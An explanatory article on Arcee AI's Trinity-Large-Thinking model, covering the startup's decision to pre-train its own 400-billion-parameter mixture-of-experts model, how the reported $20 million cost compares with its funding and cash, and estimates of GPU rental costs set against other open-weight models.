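# Arcee AI's bet of half its venture capital on Trinity-Large-Thinking

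## Arcee AI and the April 2026 report

Arcee AI is a San Francisco company of about 30 people that builds language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and lets anyone download them for free. On April 1, 2026, it released Trinity-Large-Thinking, its most ambitious model so far, for jobs that take many steps. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, the project cost about $20 million, roughly half of the venture capital the company had raised. Accounts of the exact share differ, and the $20 million also paid for Arcee's smaller models. The chief executive, Mark McQuade, said "I bet the company on it" when he spoke to Garfinkle (2026) for *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million*.

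### What kind of model it is

A language model takes in text and produces more text one token at a time. A token is often a word or part of a word, and Trinity's vocabulary has 200,000 of them. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model's software splits numbers into groups of three digits, counting from the right, so 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567. This lines up hundreds with hundreds and thousands with thousands, which earlier research had found to improve a model's arithmetic.

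The model's output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter changes the output a little, and you can't predict the output from any single one. Trinity Large, the model the April release is based on, has about 400 billion parameters.

Arcee publishes those numbers, which makes Trinity an open-weight model. Microsoft (2026), whose venture fund has invested in Arcee, defines such models as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure." Customers of a closed model can only send requests to its maker's computers, whereas users of an open-weight model can keep running it even if its maker goes out of business. An open-weight release need not include the training data or the code. Arcee's license, Apache 2.0, also permits commercial use, so a competitor can sell access to Trinity without paying Arcee.

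Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small part of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Writing about the smaller Trinity models in December 2025, VentureBeat compared the design to a call center with 128 specialized agents, only a few of whom handle any one call. Trinity Large has 256 experts and picks four of them for each token, so it uses about 13 billion parameters at a time, a little over 3 percent of the total. The 1.56 percent that VentureBeat gave in January 2026 is the share of experts, four out of 256. Unlike a call center, which routes each caller once, the model chooses experts again for every token. Whoever runs it therefore needs machines that can hold all 400 billion parameters. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter and podcast, that one server with eight Nvidia H100 processors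 can do this if it stores the parameters at reduced precision.

Training a model like this starts with pre-training, which is by far the larger part of the work. The model processes an enormous amount of text, 17 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, and training adjusts its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but hasn't been trained to answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", as if the text were a list of quiz questions.

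Post-training turns the base model into something people can use, such as an assistant or a specialist. Similarly, a law firm might take a new graduate with a general education and spend months teaching them to draft letters the firm's way. This second stage was Arcee's whole business for its first two years.

The "Thinking" in the April model's name refers to post-training that makes it a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, describes a marked-off block of these steps before each reply. Sirovatka and colleagues mention lengths of tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens for models of this type. Arcee wanted the ability for agents, programs in which a model carries out a job over many steps and uses other software, such as a search engine.

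### From other developers' models to its own

McQuade started Arcee in 2023 after working at Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. *Joining Arcee.ai!*, a post by julsimon, another former Hugging Face employee, names McQuade and Brian Benedict, who had also worked there, as the founders. LabIndex's online directory entry, *Arcee*, adds a third founder, Jacob Solawetz, and lists him in the technology job that Atkins now holds.

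Arcee's first product was small models for business. When VentureBeat published *Small Language Models Rising as Arcee AI lands $24M Series A* (2024), the company had 25 employees and $2 million in revenue, and hoped to turn a profit by early 2025. It took models that other developers had released, chiefly Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models, and post-trained them on a customer's own data for narrow jobs like tax assistance or answering staff questions about HR. Customers signed annual contracts, and the larger ones preferred to run the software in their own private cloud environments. McQuade told VentureBeat that a model for HR doesn't need to know which film won Best Picture in 1967. "You don't need to go that big for business use cases," he said, adding that models with 7 billion parameters were doing very well. Within a year and a half, Arcee was training a model more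 than fifty times that size.

In between, the supply of models to work on changed. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a mixed reception, amid reports of quality problems and manipulated test scores. It then retreated from the top end of open-weight models, as VentureBeat recounted a year later. McQuade told Interconnects that Mistral had largely stopped releasing its models in full, though Atkins noted in the same conversation that it had since returned to permissive licenses. The best open models now came from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). McQuade put the Chinese share of the top open models at more than 90 percent.

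This was awkward for Arcee because many of its customers would not use a Chinese model. Atkins recalled that the company did some work on Qwen but dropped it when clients objected. *The Trinity Manifesto*, Arcee's December 2025 explanation of its new course, says that buyers increasingly ask, for compliance reasons, where a base model came from, what data went into it and which licenses govern it, and that a company that has only post-trained someone else's model often cannot answer.

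It is hard to tell how common the objection was. The evidence is the recollection of people with a model to sell, and it includes no count of lost contracts. Other American firms were willing to use Chinese models. VentureBeat reported that by April 2026 Nvidia and Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, had both released their own variants of them. Atkins himself was wary of selling Trinity on the basis that it was American. He told Interconnects that companies whose lawyers rule out Chinese models would be a good market for Trinity, "but ultimately people are gonna use the best."

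Arcee AI also had technical reasons. According to the company, extra post-training had begun to bring diminishing returns on some demanding jobs, and the failures pointed to abilities missing from the base model that tuning could not supply. The company expected business software to keep learning from its users after installation, and thought that building such software would require control over the whole of training. Its underlying worry was dependence on other companies' models. Atkins said that if Arcee failed, he wanted the cause to be its own poor execution and not another company's decision to stop releasing good models.

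McQuade also saw a gap in the market. He told Interconnects that no startup wants to compete head-on with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and that in open weights those companies mostly "don't sit in there." OpenAI had, however, released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, in the summer of 2025, and Google released its Gemma 4 family, under the same Apache license, shortly before Trinity-Large-Thinking appeared. But the larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters, so an American company that wanted an open model with 400 billion had very little to choose from.

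Arcee also cut its customer work drastically to fill that gap, because the thirteen people who worked on the models every day would otherwise have trained models for customers. McQuade described this as "abandoning essentially the whole revenue angle," with the intention of coming back to it once the models existed. He added that the old income had never been repeatable or sustainable in the way the business was set up, which makes the sacrifice look smaller. Still, the cost of the bet includes the contracts Arcee turned away as well as the $20 million.

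### Nine months, five releases

*Trinity-Large-Thinking* (Atkins, 2026), published in April 2026, dates the decision to nine months earlier, or July 2025. That month Arcee AI launched AFM-4.5B, the first model it had trained from scratch, which it later called the "can we do this at all" experiment.

| Date | Release | Parameters (active per token) | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29, 2025 | AFM-4.5B | 4.5 billion (all of them) | First model Arcee pre-trained itself |
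| Early December 2025 | Trinity Nano Preview | 6 billion (1 billion) | Experimental chat model |
| Early December 2025 | Trinity Mini | 26 billion (3 billion) | Reasoning model, and rehearsal for Trinity Large |
| Late January 2026 | Trinity Large Preview | 400 billion (13 billion) | Lightly post-trained assistant |
| April 1, 2026 | Trinity-Large-Thinking | 400 billion (13 billion) | Reasoning model for agents |

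One day after the launch of AFM-4.5B, McQuade (2025), in *Arcee AI Raises Strategic Round Led by Prosperity7 and M12*, promised a model of 120 to 140 billion parameters, with 20 to 30 billion active, before the end of the year. Atkins recalls that the team "immediately knew" in July that it wanted a really big model. Perhaps the announcement lagged behind the researchers' plans, or perhaps "really big" meant something smaller that summer. By December the figure was 420 billion, and the finished model has about 400 billion parameters, three times as many as announced in July, but with roughly half as many active on each token.

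Arcee also loosened its license terms over the same period. VentureBeat reported that the first license for AFM-4.5B allowed free use only by companies with less than $1.75 million in annual revenue, while larger companies had to get a license from Arcee. Atkins told Interconnects that the restriction turned out to matter little to Arcee, whose business was training custom versions. The company switched to Apache 2.0, the license all the Trinity models use.

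Arcee trained Nano and Mini mainly as practice. It had learned from AFM-4.5B that a plan can look complete on paper and still run into serious trouble, and it wanted to find such problems on models small enough to afford. Arcee planned Mini for this purpose. The team started Nano because it had computing time left over, and the early results were good enough that it finished training the model. Arcee described Nano to users as charming and possibly unstable.

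Trinity Large Preview and Trinity-Large-Thinking share a base model from a single pre-training run. Arcee gave Preview a light round of post-training, then spent two more months working on Thinking. Much of the spending behind The Decoder's April story therefore took place earlier. Arcee had announced the $20 million in January along with Preview, in a passage that Interconnects reprinted. The company admitted that it had "never pretrained anything remotely like this before" and could not afford endless retries.

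Trinity-Large-Thinking has remained Arcee's flagship model. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in September 2026, according to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026). After that, Arcee's home page, *Building Open Intelligence*, still listed Trinity-Large-Thinking first among its models.

### Frontier-scale and frontier

Arcee and the journalists who cover it often use the word "frontier," in two different senses. A frontier-scale model is about as large as the biggest models, while a frontier model is about as good as the best ones. Size helps with ability but does not guarantee it. Sometimes the word means very little. In 2025, for example, Arcee AI's *Announcing Arcee Foundation Models* applied it to AFM-4.5B, a model small enough to run on a smartphone.

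Arcee AI called Trinity Large "fully frontier sized," which is a reasonable claim, since its 400 billion parameters put it among the large open models. Some are larger, though. Lambert pointed out in the Interconnects interview that DeepSeek's models have over 600 billion parameters and Kimi about a trillion. The total also makes Trinity seem somewhat larger than it is in use, because only 13 billion parameters are active per token. GLM 4.5, the Chinese model that Atkins's team took as its target, is about the same size overall by his figures but uses 34 billion per token.

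The claim about ability is weaker. Atkins wrote in April that Thinking was "on many axes" the strongest open model from outside China, a comparison that excludes closed models and Chinese ones. The Decoder found it close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on some tests of agent work but well behind on general knowledge and reasoning. Five months later, McQuade still described Arcee as trying to catch the best open models. "We're chasing GLM Flash," he told Garfinkle, referring to a model from the Beijing company Z.ai.

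## How much was spent, and what share of the company's money it was

In its January 2026 announcement, reprinted by Interconnects, Arcee described the $20 million as an all-in cost that included computing, salaries, data, storage and operations, and added, "4 Models got us here in 6 months." Much of the later coverage repeated the figure without saying what it included. VentureBeat wrote in January that Arcee had trained Trinity Large for about $20 million "over just 33 days," and in April that the company had committed $20 million to "a single 33-day training run."

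If the $20 million paid for only one run, a startup copying Arcee would need that much for five weeks of computing, plus the cost of staff, data and practice models. If it also covered those other costs, the run itself was much cheaper.

### What the $20 million paid for

The evidence supports the company's version. The 33-day figure is accurate, but Atkins told VentureBeat that it covered only pre-training, and Arcee had many other expenses. He told Interconnects that Trinity Nano took a little over thirty days on 512 Nvidia H200 processors, and Trinity Mini about forty-five days. Another expense was the data, which the startup DatologyAI prepared. According to Sirovatka and colleagues, DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by having models rewrite existing web pages.

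Arcee described the same scope again in September, when Dina reported that the company's "entire 2025 model lineup" had cost about $20 million, including salaries. Garfinkle, who interviewed McQuade, also wrote that the sum covered four models. VentureBeat seems to have mistakenly combined two correct numbers.

The January passage doesn't name the four models. The best list comes from Atkins, who wrote in April that "4.5B, Nano and Mini" came before Large, so the four are AFM-4.5B, Trinity Nano, Trinity Mini and Trinity Large. On the model card, Atkins and his colleagues also list four checkpoints of Trinity Large, which are copies of its weights saved at different points in training: Thinking, Preview, the finished base model and an earlier copy from the 10-trillion-token mark. These can't be the four models of January, because Arcee had not finished Thinking by then.

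It is unclear whether the $20 million covers all of AFM-4.5B's training. Atkins told Interconnects that the six-month sprint began with the model's release, so Arcee must have paid for its training before then. Either Arcee was counting the six months from its first release to its last, or the $20 million leaves out some early spending. The September reference to a "2025 model lineup" suggests that the model is included. The cost of each model is also hard to separate because Arcee reused the AFM-4.5B dataset for Nano and Mini, adding more math and code.

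Arcee did not break down the total by category in either statement. If the thirteen people who worked on the models every day cost $300,000 a year each (an assumption, not a figure from Arcee), salaries for six months came to about $2 million. If Arcee counted all thirty employees at that rate, salaries came to $4.5 million, leaving about $2.5 million less for computing and data.

Another customer might have to pay more than the $20 million Arcee spent, because Arcee's suppliers stood to gain from the model's publicity and may have offered better terms. Atkins described DatologyAI as almost an extension of Arcee's research team and said a good model was good for DatologyAI too. Several employees of Prime Intellect, which managed the computing clusters, co-wrote the technical report.

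### The two months after January

Arcee published the figure two months before it released Trinity-Large-Thinking, when some of the work on the reasoning model had already started. Shortly before the January launch, Atkins gave Interconnects test scores from an unfinished version and said the team wanted "a whole month of extra RL" (reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for good answers). The extra work ended up taking two months.

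Arcee also changed computers. It post-trained Preview on the same 2,048 Nvidia B300 processors it had used for pre-training, but in April Atkins wrote that post-training had used 1,152 H100s, an older type. This suggests a separate bill, most of which would have come after the January count. If the H100s ran nonstop for two months, they used about 1.7 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour), so each dollar of hourly rent per processor added about $1.7 million. Atkins didn't say how many hours they ran, so the cost could be far lower.

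The September figure probably doesn't include this later work, since Arcee tied it to the 2025 lineup and Thinking came out in April 2026. But "about $20 million" is imprecise enough to include an extra million or two. The sum most likely covers Trinity Large up to Preview and leaves out most of the work that turned it into Thinking. If so, The Decoder's headline that Arcee spent half its venture capital on the reasoning model is wrong, because the figure includes the cost of three smaller models and omits much of the cost of the final stage.

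### The money Arcee had raised

Arcee announced three funding rounds before 2026. It raised $5.5 million in a seed round in January 2024. VentureBeat reported that a $24 million Series A led by Emergence Capital followed six months later. On July 30, 2025, McQuade announced what he called a strategic round but did not disclose the amount. Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, and Microsoft's fund M12 led the round, joined by Hitachi Ventures, Wipro, Samsung Next and JC2 Ventures.

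The missing amount explains why the published totals disagree. In December 2025, VentureBeat put Arcee's funding to date at $29.5 million, which is the seed round plus the Series A. The next month it gave just under $50 million. The December total was lower because it left out the July round, not because Arcee raised $20 million between the two reports. VentureBeat's April article adds to the confusion by saying that the Series A alone brought the total to just under $50 million.

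*美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, gives a third total, $50 million, and a valuation of $240 million. Subtracting the two earlier rounds leaves about $20 million for the strategic round, assuming Arcee had no other unannounced funding.

The July investors put in roughly what the whole project cost, but they heard a different plan. In the announcement, McQuade promised more compact models for business, new tools for customers, sales partnerships around the world and a doubling of the research and engineering teams. Atkins told Interconnects that Arcee "never raised as, like, a foundation model company," meaning one that trains general-purpose models from scratch. It had never signed up for thousands of processors before, and 64 had been enough for its post-training work. By April 2026 it employed only about five more people than in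 the summer of 2024, so most of the new money evidently didn't go into hiring.

### Forty percent or two-thirds

The $20 million is 40 percent of the $50 million Arcee raised. VentureBeat's "nearly half" and The Decoder's "roughly half" round that up generously.

McQuade gives a much higher percentage. In January he told Interconnects that Arcee had committed "sixty-five, seventy percent of our capital to these models." In September he repeated the range to Garfinkle and added that the company had $30 million in the bank when it decided to go ahead. That works out to between $19.5 million and $21 million, which is consistent with the $20 million in the other accounts. His percentage is higher because he divided by the cash Arcee had left, while the journalists divided by everything investors had ever put in.

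McQuade's $30 million is a bank balance, while the $29.5 million that VentureBeat reported in December is an incomplete count of money raised since 2023. The two are easy to confuse, especially as $20 million is 68 percent of the VentureBeat figure, but their similarity is a coincidence. The balance must also include money from the July round. Arcee had raised a total of $29.5 million before that round and was still losing money in the summer of 2024, so it could hardly have had $30 million left.

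If Arcee had raised $50 million and had $30 million in the bank, it had spent about $20 million more than it took in over its first two years. It then spent about another $20 million in roughly six months.

Cash on hand is a better measure of how risky the bet was than total funding, because a company can't pay wages with money it has already spent. Suppose two startups have each raised $50 million, but one still has $45 million and the other has $22 million. A $20 million project would take 40 percent of the total raised in both cases. It would leave the first startup with $25 million and the second with $2 million, perhaps enough for a few months of wages.

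By McQuade's percentages, Arcee had between $9 million and $10.5 million left. That had to cover the remaining post-training, the servers and the payroll until customers or investors paid, and Arcee had turned away most of its customer work. It did not announce its next funding round until September 2026, more than seven months after Preview. If Trinity Large had failed, Arcee could not have paid for another $20 million effort with its remaining cash. A second attempt could have cost less, though, because Arcee would still have had the training data, the software and the lessons from the smaller models.

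A bank balance is also an imperfect measure, because it leaves out money that customers owe and bills the company has agreed to pay. Total funding raised is more useful to an investor judging how much a company has achieved with its backers' money. By that measure Arcee looks thrifty, which may be why the 40 percent figure usually appears in articles praising its efficiency.

When Garfinkle asked why he hadn't tried something smaller, McQuade answered, "Gosh, adrenaline?" and went on, "If you fail, you fail, and at least you tried." According to 凤凰网科技, he told the Wall Street Journal that he wanted to prove Arcee could do this with so little money.

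Arcee spent the money in stages, training Nano and Mini before the large model. Atkins told Interconnects that Arcee settled the schedule for both only after it knew when it would get the big cluster. The company had therefore arranged its most expensive step before it finished the smaller models, and it is unclear whether it could have backed out after a poor result from Mini.

### When Arcee made the bet

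McQuade and Atkins both say that Arcee decided in July 2025 to commit the $20 million. VentureBeat's April article dates the commitment to early 2026, which is too late. VentureBeat itself had reported in early December 2025 that Trinity Large was already training on the B300 cluster. If the 33-day run had started by then, it ended by early January, which left a few weeks for Preview's light post-training. 凤凰网科技 reports that Arcee bet most of its remaining cash at the end of 2025, which fits the date of the run but not of the decision.

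The decision looks bolder if Arcee made it in July 2025 than in early 2026. In July 2025, Arcee had one small model of its own and had never trained a mixture-of-experts model from scratch. By early 2026, it had two working Trinity models and had finished, or nearly finished, pre-training the third.

The table lists the published claims by date. Where a source gave no percentage, or only a phrase such as "roughly half," the last column gives a calculated percentage.

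| Claim | Source | Numerator | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models in six months for $20 million | Arcee, in Interconnects, January 2026 | $20 million, all-in | None given | None |
| "sixty-five, seventy percent of our capital" | McQuade, in Interconnects, January 2026 | Money committed to the models, no dollar figure | Arcee's capital, no dollar figure | 65–70% |
| A $20 million run that staked the company | VentureBeat, January 2026 | $20 million, all assigned to Trinity Large | Just under $50 million raised | Just over 40% |
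| "nearly half their total funding" | VentureBeat, April 2026 | $20 million, all assigned to the 33-day run | Just under $50 million raised | Just over 40% |
| Roughly half of all venture capital | The Decoder, April 2026 | About $20 million, assigned to Trinity-Large-Thinking | Venture capital raised to date, no dollar figure | 40% if the total was $50 million |
| Most of the remaining cash | 凤凰网科技, August 2026 | Budget of about $20 million for Trinity Large | Remaining cash, no dollar figure | 67% if the cash was $30 million |
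| "65% to 70% of our capital" | McQuade, in Garfinkle, September 2026 | About $20 million for four models | $30 million in the bank | 65–70% |
| The 2025 lineup for about $20 million | Arcee, in Dina, September 2026 | About $20 million, all-in | $30 million in the bank, from McQuade's account | 67% |

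## Working out the cost of the training run

Arcee has not published what it paid to rent the processors that trained Trinity Large, but an outsider can estimate it from the size of the cluster and the length of the run. The Decoder, citing the company, reports that training used 2,048 Nvidia B300s for 33 days, or about 1.62 million GPU-hours. At $4 per GPU-hour, that would have cost about $6.5 million, roughly a third of the $20 million that Arcee spent on all its models.

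That figure is an estimate, and most of the uncertainty lies in the $4. The processor count is solid, since Sirovatka and colleagues and an NVIDIA customer story both give 2,048. The transcript of the Interconnects interview has Atkins saying "twenty-two thousand forty-eight," which would put the bill at about $70 million, but software produced the transcript, and the extra twenty thousand is almost certainly an error.

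### What a B300 cost to rent

B300s were new in late 2025. One European cloud company began renting them out in November, the month it started changing its name from DataCrunch to Verda. Its product page from that time, DataCrunch's *NVIDIA® B300 SXM6*, lists them at $4.95 an hour on demand. The price calculator on the DataCrunch home page showed prices as low as $3.71, probably for customers who committed to a longer rental.

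Verda also advertised a spot price of $1.24 in its November newsletter. Spot processors are cheap because the seller can take them back at short notice. They suit small jobs that can stop and start, but the processors in a training run work in step, so losing a few can halt the rest. Arcee kept spare machines and had software for quick restarts, which helps when a server breaks but not when the seller takes back the cluster.

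None of these prices was for a cluster as large as Arcee's. DataCrunch rented out up to eight B300s at a time and was planning self-service clusters of up to 128, a sixteenth of the 2,048 Arcee needed. Customers have to negotiate for a cluster that size. Large orders usually get a discount, but Arcee wanted brand-new hardware by a fixed date, which weakened its bargaining position. Atkins told Interconnects that getting the cluster took quite a while, and that only B300s would let Arcee train a model of this size by January.

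Two other sources help narrow the range. A press release from Ionstream (2025), a Houston cloud company, offered the B200 at $3.50 an hour on one-month contracts that August, with lower prices for longer ones. The B200 is the B300's predecessor and runs at the same speed in the number format Arcee used. *NVIDIA B300*, an undated page from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the B300 at $2.26 an hour from the largest cloud companies, $2.52 from specialist ones and $3.00 at retail. Those rates come from a model of what the machines cost to own and run, so buyers may not have been able to get them.

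| Rate | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 1.62 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| DataCrunch, spot, November 2025 | $1.24 | $2.0 million |
| SemiAnalysis, largest cloud companies, modeled | $2.26 | $3.7 million |
| SemiAnalysis, retail, modeled | $3.00 | $4.9 million |
| Ionstream, B200 for one month, August 2025 | $3.50 | $5.7 million |
| DataCrunch, lowest price apart from spot | $3.71 | $6.0 million |
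| Round figure for this estimate | $4.00 | $6.5 million |
| DataCrunch, on demand, November 2025 | $4.95 | $8.0 million |

A cost of $5 million to $8 million seems reasonable for the run. If Arcee had committed $20 million to a single 33-day run, as VentureBeat claimed, it would have had to pay $12.33 an hour for each GPU, about two and a half times the on-demand price of a single B300 that November.

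An estimate made with later prices would have hidden the problem, because B300s became more expensive. Verda's later price list, *On-demand NVIDIA® GPU instances*, gives a rate of $7.50 an hour for the B300, up from $4.95. In October 2026, Thunder Compute, which compares cloud prices, found on-demand rates from $7.10 at the startup Modal to $17.80 at Amazon. The same 1.62 million hours would cost between $11.5 million and $28.9 million at those rates, so $20 million would look about right for the run alone. A startup that reserved a whole cluster would presumably pay less than the on-demand price, but repeating the run might still cost more than Arcee paid.

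### Checking the estimate by counting operations

Another way to check the run is to count the arithmetic in it. Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for every token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, run the token through the model, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter afterward. For Trinity Large, that gives:

6 × 13 billion active parameters × 17 trillion tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations

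The cluster had 1.62 million GPU-hours, or 5.84 billion GPU-seconds, to complete the training run, so each GPU averaged about 227 trillion useful operations per second.

SemiAnalysis lists the B300's rated speed as 2,250 trillion operations per second in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits, and 4,500 trillion in the more compact FP8. Arcee had planned to use an 8-bit format for much of the arithmetic but went back to BF16 when early attempts at the run failed. The run should therefore be compared with the BF16 speed, which puts its hardware utilization, the share of the rated speed that went into useful work, at about 10 percent.

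The published numbers pass this test, since the cluster could easily have done the work in 33 days. The test would have revealed a serious mistake, such as putting all 400 billion parameters into the formula even though Trinity uses only a few of its experts for each token. With that mistake, each processor would have needed to perform nearly 7,000 trillion operations per second, about three times what a B300 can do in BF16.

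The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, because the work it takes depends on the length of the text, not the number of parameters. The layer sizes in the technical report allow a rough correction. In 15 of Trinity Large's 60 layers, a token can look back over the whole training passage of 8,192 tokens, and in the other 45 over at most 4,096. Attention therefore adds at most 15 billion operations per token to the formula's 78 billion, which would raise utilization to about 12 percent. The real figure is a bit lower, because Arcee prevented the model from comparing tokens across separate documents in the same passage.

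So even with attention included, the processors used less than half of their capacity for useful arithmetic. In a mixture-of-experts model, the software has to keep sending tokens to whichever processors hold the chosen experts, which takes time. The B300 was also so new that much of the software did not support it properly. Sirovatka and colleagues describe searching through nightly test versions of PyTorch, the standard software for training models, because the early ones did not fully support the B300 and later ones made it slower. An upgrade partway through the run made training about 5 percent faster. Atkins told Interconnects that it was a little frightening to know that "we're not getting the most out of these that we possibly could."

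Doubling GPU utilization would have halved the length of the run and saved about $3 million at $4 per GPU-hour. But the tuning needed to achieve that would also have taken time, and Arcee wanted to release the model in January.

### Time on the cluster outside the 33 days

A cluster of this size costs about $197,000 a day at $4 per GPU-hour, whether or not the training is working. Atkins told Interconnects that the first ten days went badly, with the run starting well and then breaking down at around a trillion tokens. At the average speed of the finished run, a trillion tokens takes about two days, so there was time for perhaps five attempts.

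It is unclear whether the 33 days include the ten days of failed attempts. If they don't, those attempts used another 490,000 GPU-hours, worth about $2 million. If they do, the successful run took 23 days, and its utilization was closer to 14 percent.

The data center also took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs, and whether Arcee paid for that time would depend on its contract. Arcee did the light post-training for Preview on the same machines, and Sirovatka and colleagues say only that pre-training took up most of the cluster time. Each extra week would have cost about $1.4 million.

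### The rest of the $20 million

The smaller models are the next largest computing cost that an outsider can estimate. In the Interconnects interview, Atkins said at one point that Nano and Mini were trained on 512 H100s and at another that it was 512 H200s. H200s is correct, since the technical report and Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto* both say so. The difference hardly changes the estimate, because an H200 is an H100 with more memory and does arithmetic at the same speed.

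Nano's thirty days on 512 processors come to about 369,000 GPU-hours, and Mini's forty-five days to about 553,000. Together the two models used about 920,000, more than half as many as Trinity Large, though on older and cheaper processors. SemiAnalysis put on-demand H100s at $2.00 to $2.70 an hour in March 2026, and Verda charges about a quarter more for an H200 than for an H100. At $3 an hour, the two models cost about $2.8 million. This may be too high, because Arcee started Nano on 256 processors and Mini on 64 before moving both to 512, and Atkins's day counts may include that slower period.

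Subtracting $6.5 million for Trinity Large and $2.8 million for the two smaller models leaves $10.7 million for staff, data, experiments and AFM-4.5B.

AFM-4.5B was small, but it used all of its parameters for every token. By the same formula, training it on about 8 trillion tokens took 2.2 × 10²³ operations, more than Mini needed. Models of this simpler kind usually use the hardware efficiently. At 40 percent of an H100's rated speed, the training would have taken about 150,000 GPU-hours, or about 660,000 if it ran only as efficiently as Mini. At $2.50 an hour, it cost between $0.4 million and $1.7 million, though Arcee may not have counted this in the $20 million.

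The synthetic data could have cost more than any of the small models. Arcee AI wrote in December 2025 that DatologyAI had generated 10 trillion tokens of it over the previous month, on clusters that peaked at 2,048 H100s. The technical report and a case study by DatologyAI both say "over 8 trillion," with another 12 trillion tokens from the web, and are probably more accurate because they came later. Running all 2,048 H100s for 30 days would have taken 1.47 million GPU-hours, nearly as many as the main run, and cost about $3.7 million, but 2,048 was the peak, so the real total must be lower. Prime Intellect supplied the H100s. Arcee may have paid for them directly or through DatologyAI's fee, and may not have paid the full cost.

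Arcee also had more data than it could use. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens in the finished set, sampled to keep the same balance between the three stages of the run.

| Item | Basis | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large, 33 days | 1.62 million B300-hours at $4 | $6.5 million |
| First ten days, if not part of the 33 | 0.49 million B300-hours at $4 | $0 to $2.0 million |
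| Trinity Nano and Mini | 0.92 million H200-hours at $3 | $2.8 million |
| AFM-4.5B | 0.15 to 0.66 million H100-hours at $2.50 | $0.4 to $1.7 million |
| Computing for synthetic data | At most 1.47 million H100-hours at $2.50 | Up to $3.7 million |
| Salaries for six months | 13 to 30 people at an assumed $300,000 a year | $2.0 to $4.5 million |

These items total $12 million to $21 million. The $20 million also had to pay for Preview's post-training, DatologyAI's own work, storage and small experiments, so Arcee's total is believable. The table can't show much more than that, because every row uses an assumed price and the errors could easily cancel out.

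The $20 million probably excludes the later post-training of Trinity-Large-Thinking, which used 1,152 H100s. At SemiAnalysis's March 2026 rates, running them for two months would have cost between $3.3 million and $4.5 million. The actual cost was probably lower, because this estimate assumes the GPUs ran nonstop.

### Final runs and full development costs

The $6.5 million is what the industry calls the cost of the final run, the one that produced the model. The figure is useful for comparing models, but it understates how much money a company needs because it leaves out failed runs, practice models, data and wages.

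Some of the missing costs never appear in Arcee's own accounts because others paid them. These include the cost of training the language models that rewrote web pages for DatologyAI, and the stronger models that wrote instructions for Arcee's post-training data for Preview. Arcee also saved on experiments by borrowing methods that other labs had paid to test. Atkins told Interconnects that the team spent about two months choosing a design from published research, and looked for methods that another lab had already used or that came from a reputable team.

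The best-known confusion between the two kinds of cost involves DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its technical report gives 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The report explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments, but much of the coverage in January 2025 treated that figure as the cost of building the model.

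The $6.5 million is the figure comparable to DeepSeek's $5.6 million. Using Arcee's $20 million instead repeats the mistake and makes Arcee look almost four times as expensive.

Meta and OpenAI have also published the GPU-hours used to train open-weight models. The table shows what those hours would cost at DeepSeek's rate of $2 each, along with the number of operations, calculated with the same formula as before.

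| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Operations | Cost of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.79 million (H800) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 17 billion | About 22 trillion | 2.38 million (H100) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | $4.8 million |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 5.1 billion | Not published | 2.1 million (H100) | Unknown | $4.2 million |
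| Trinity Large (January 2026) | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.62 million (B300) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.5 million |

Trinity Large has the fewest GPU-hours in the table, but a B300 is rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100 or H800 in BF16. Arcee therefore rented the equivalent of about 3.7 million H100-hours, the most of the four, but got less computation out of them. DeepSeek-V3 took two and a half times as many operations as Trinity Large for slightly less money, so each operation cost Arcee nearly three times as much.

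The gap comes from utilization rather than rental prices. At $4 an hour, a B300 is slightly cheaper for its rated speed than an H800 at $2. By the same formula, DeepSeek's H800s averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, more than Arcee got from the much faster B300. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in FP8, which Arcee had given up, and had written its software for hardware it already knew well. Different assumed rents would change the size of the gap, but Arcee would have had to pay less than $1.50 an hour per B300 to close it.

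Trinity Large was affordable mainly because training it took little computation for its size. If it had used 37 billion active parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, training on the same cluster at the same utilization would have taken about 94 days and cost about $18 million.

Llama 4 Maverick is the closest match in shape, with about 400 billion total parameters. Its figure of 2.38 million GPU-hours also leaves out a lot of computation. Meta trained Maverick partly on the outputs of Llama 4 Behemoth, a far bigger model that it never released, and the figure does not include Behemoth's training.

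Chinese developers' costs are harder to establish. In November 2025, CNBC cited an unnamed source as saying that Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 Thinking for $4.6 million. Moonshot's team replied in an online Q&A that the number was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it.

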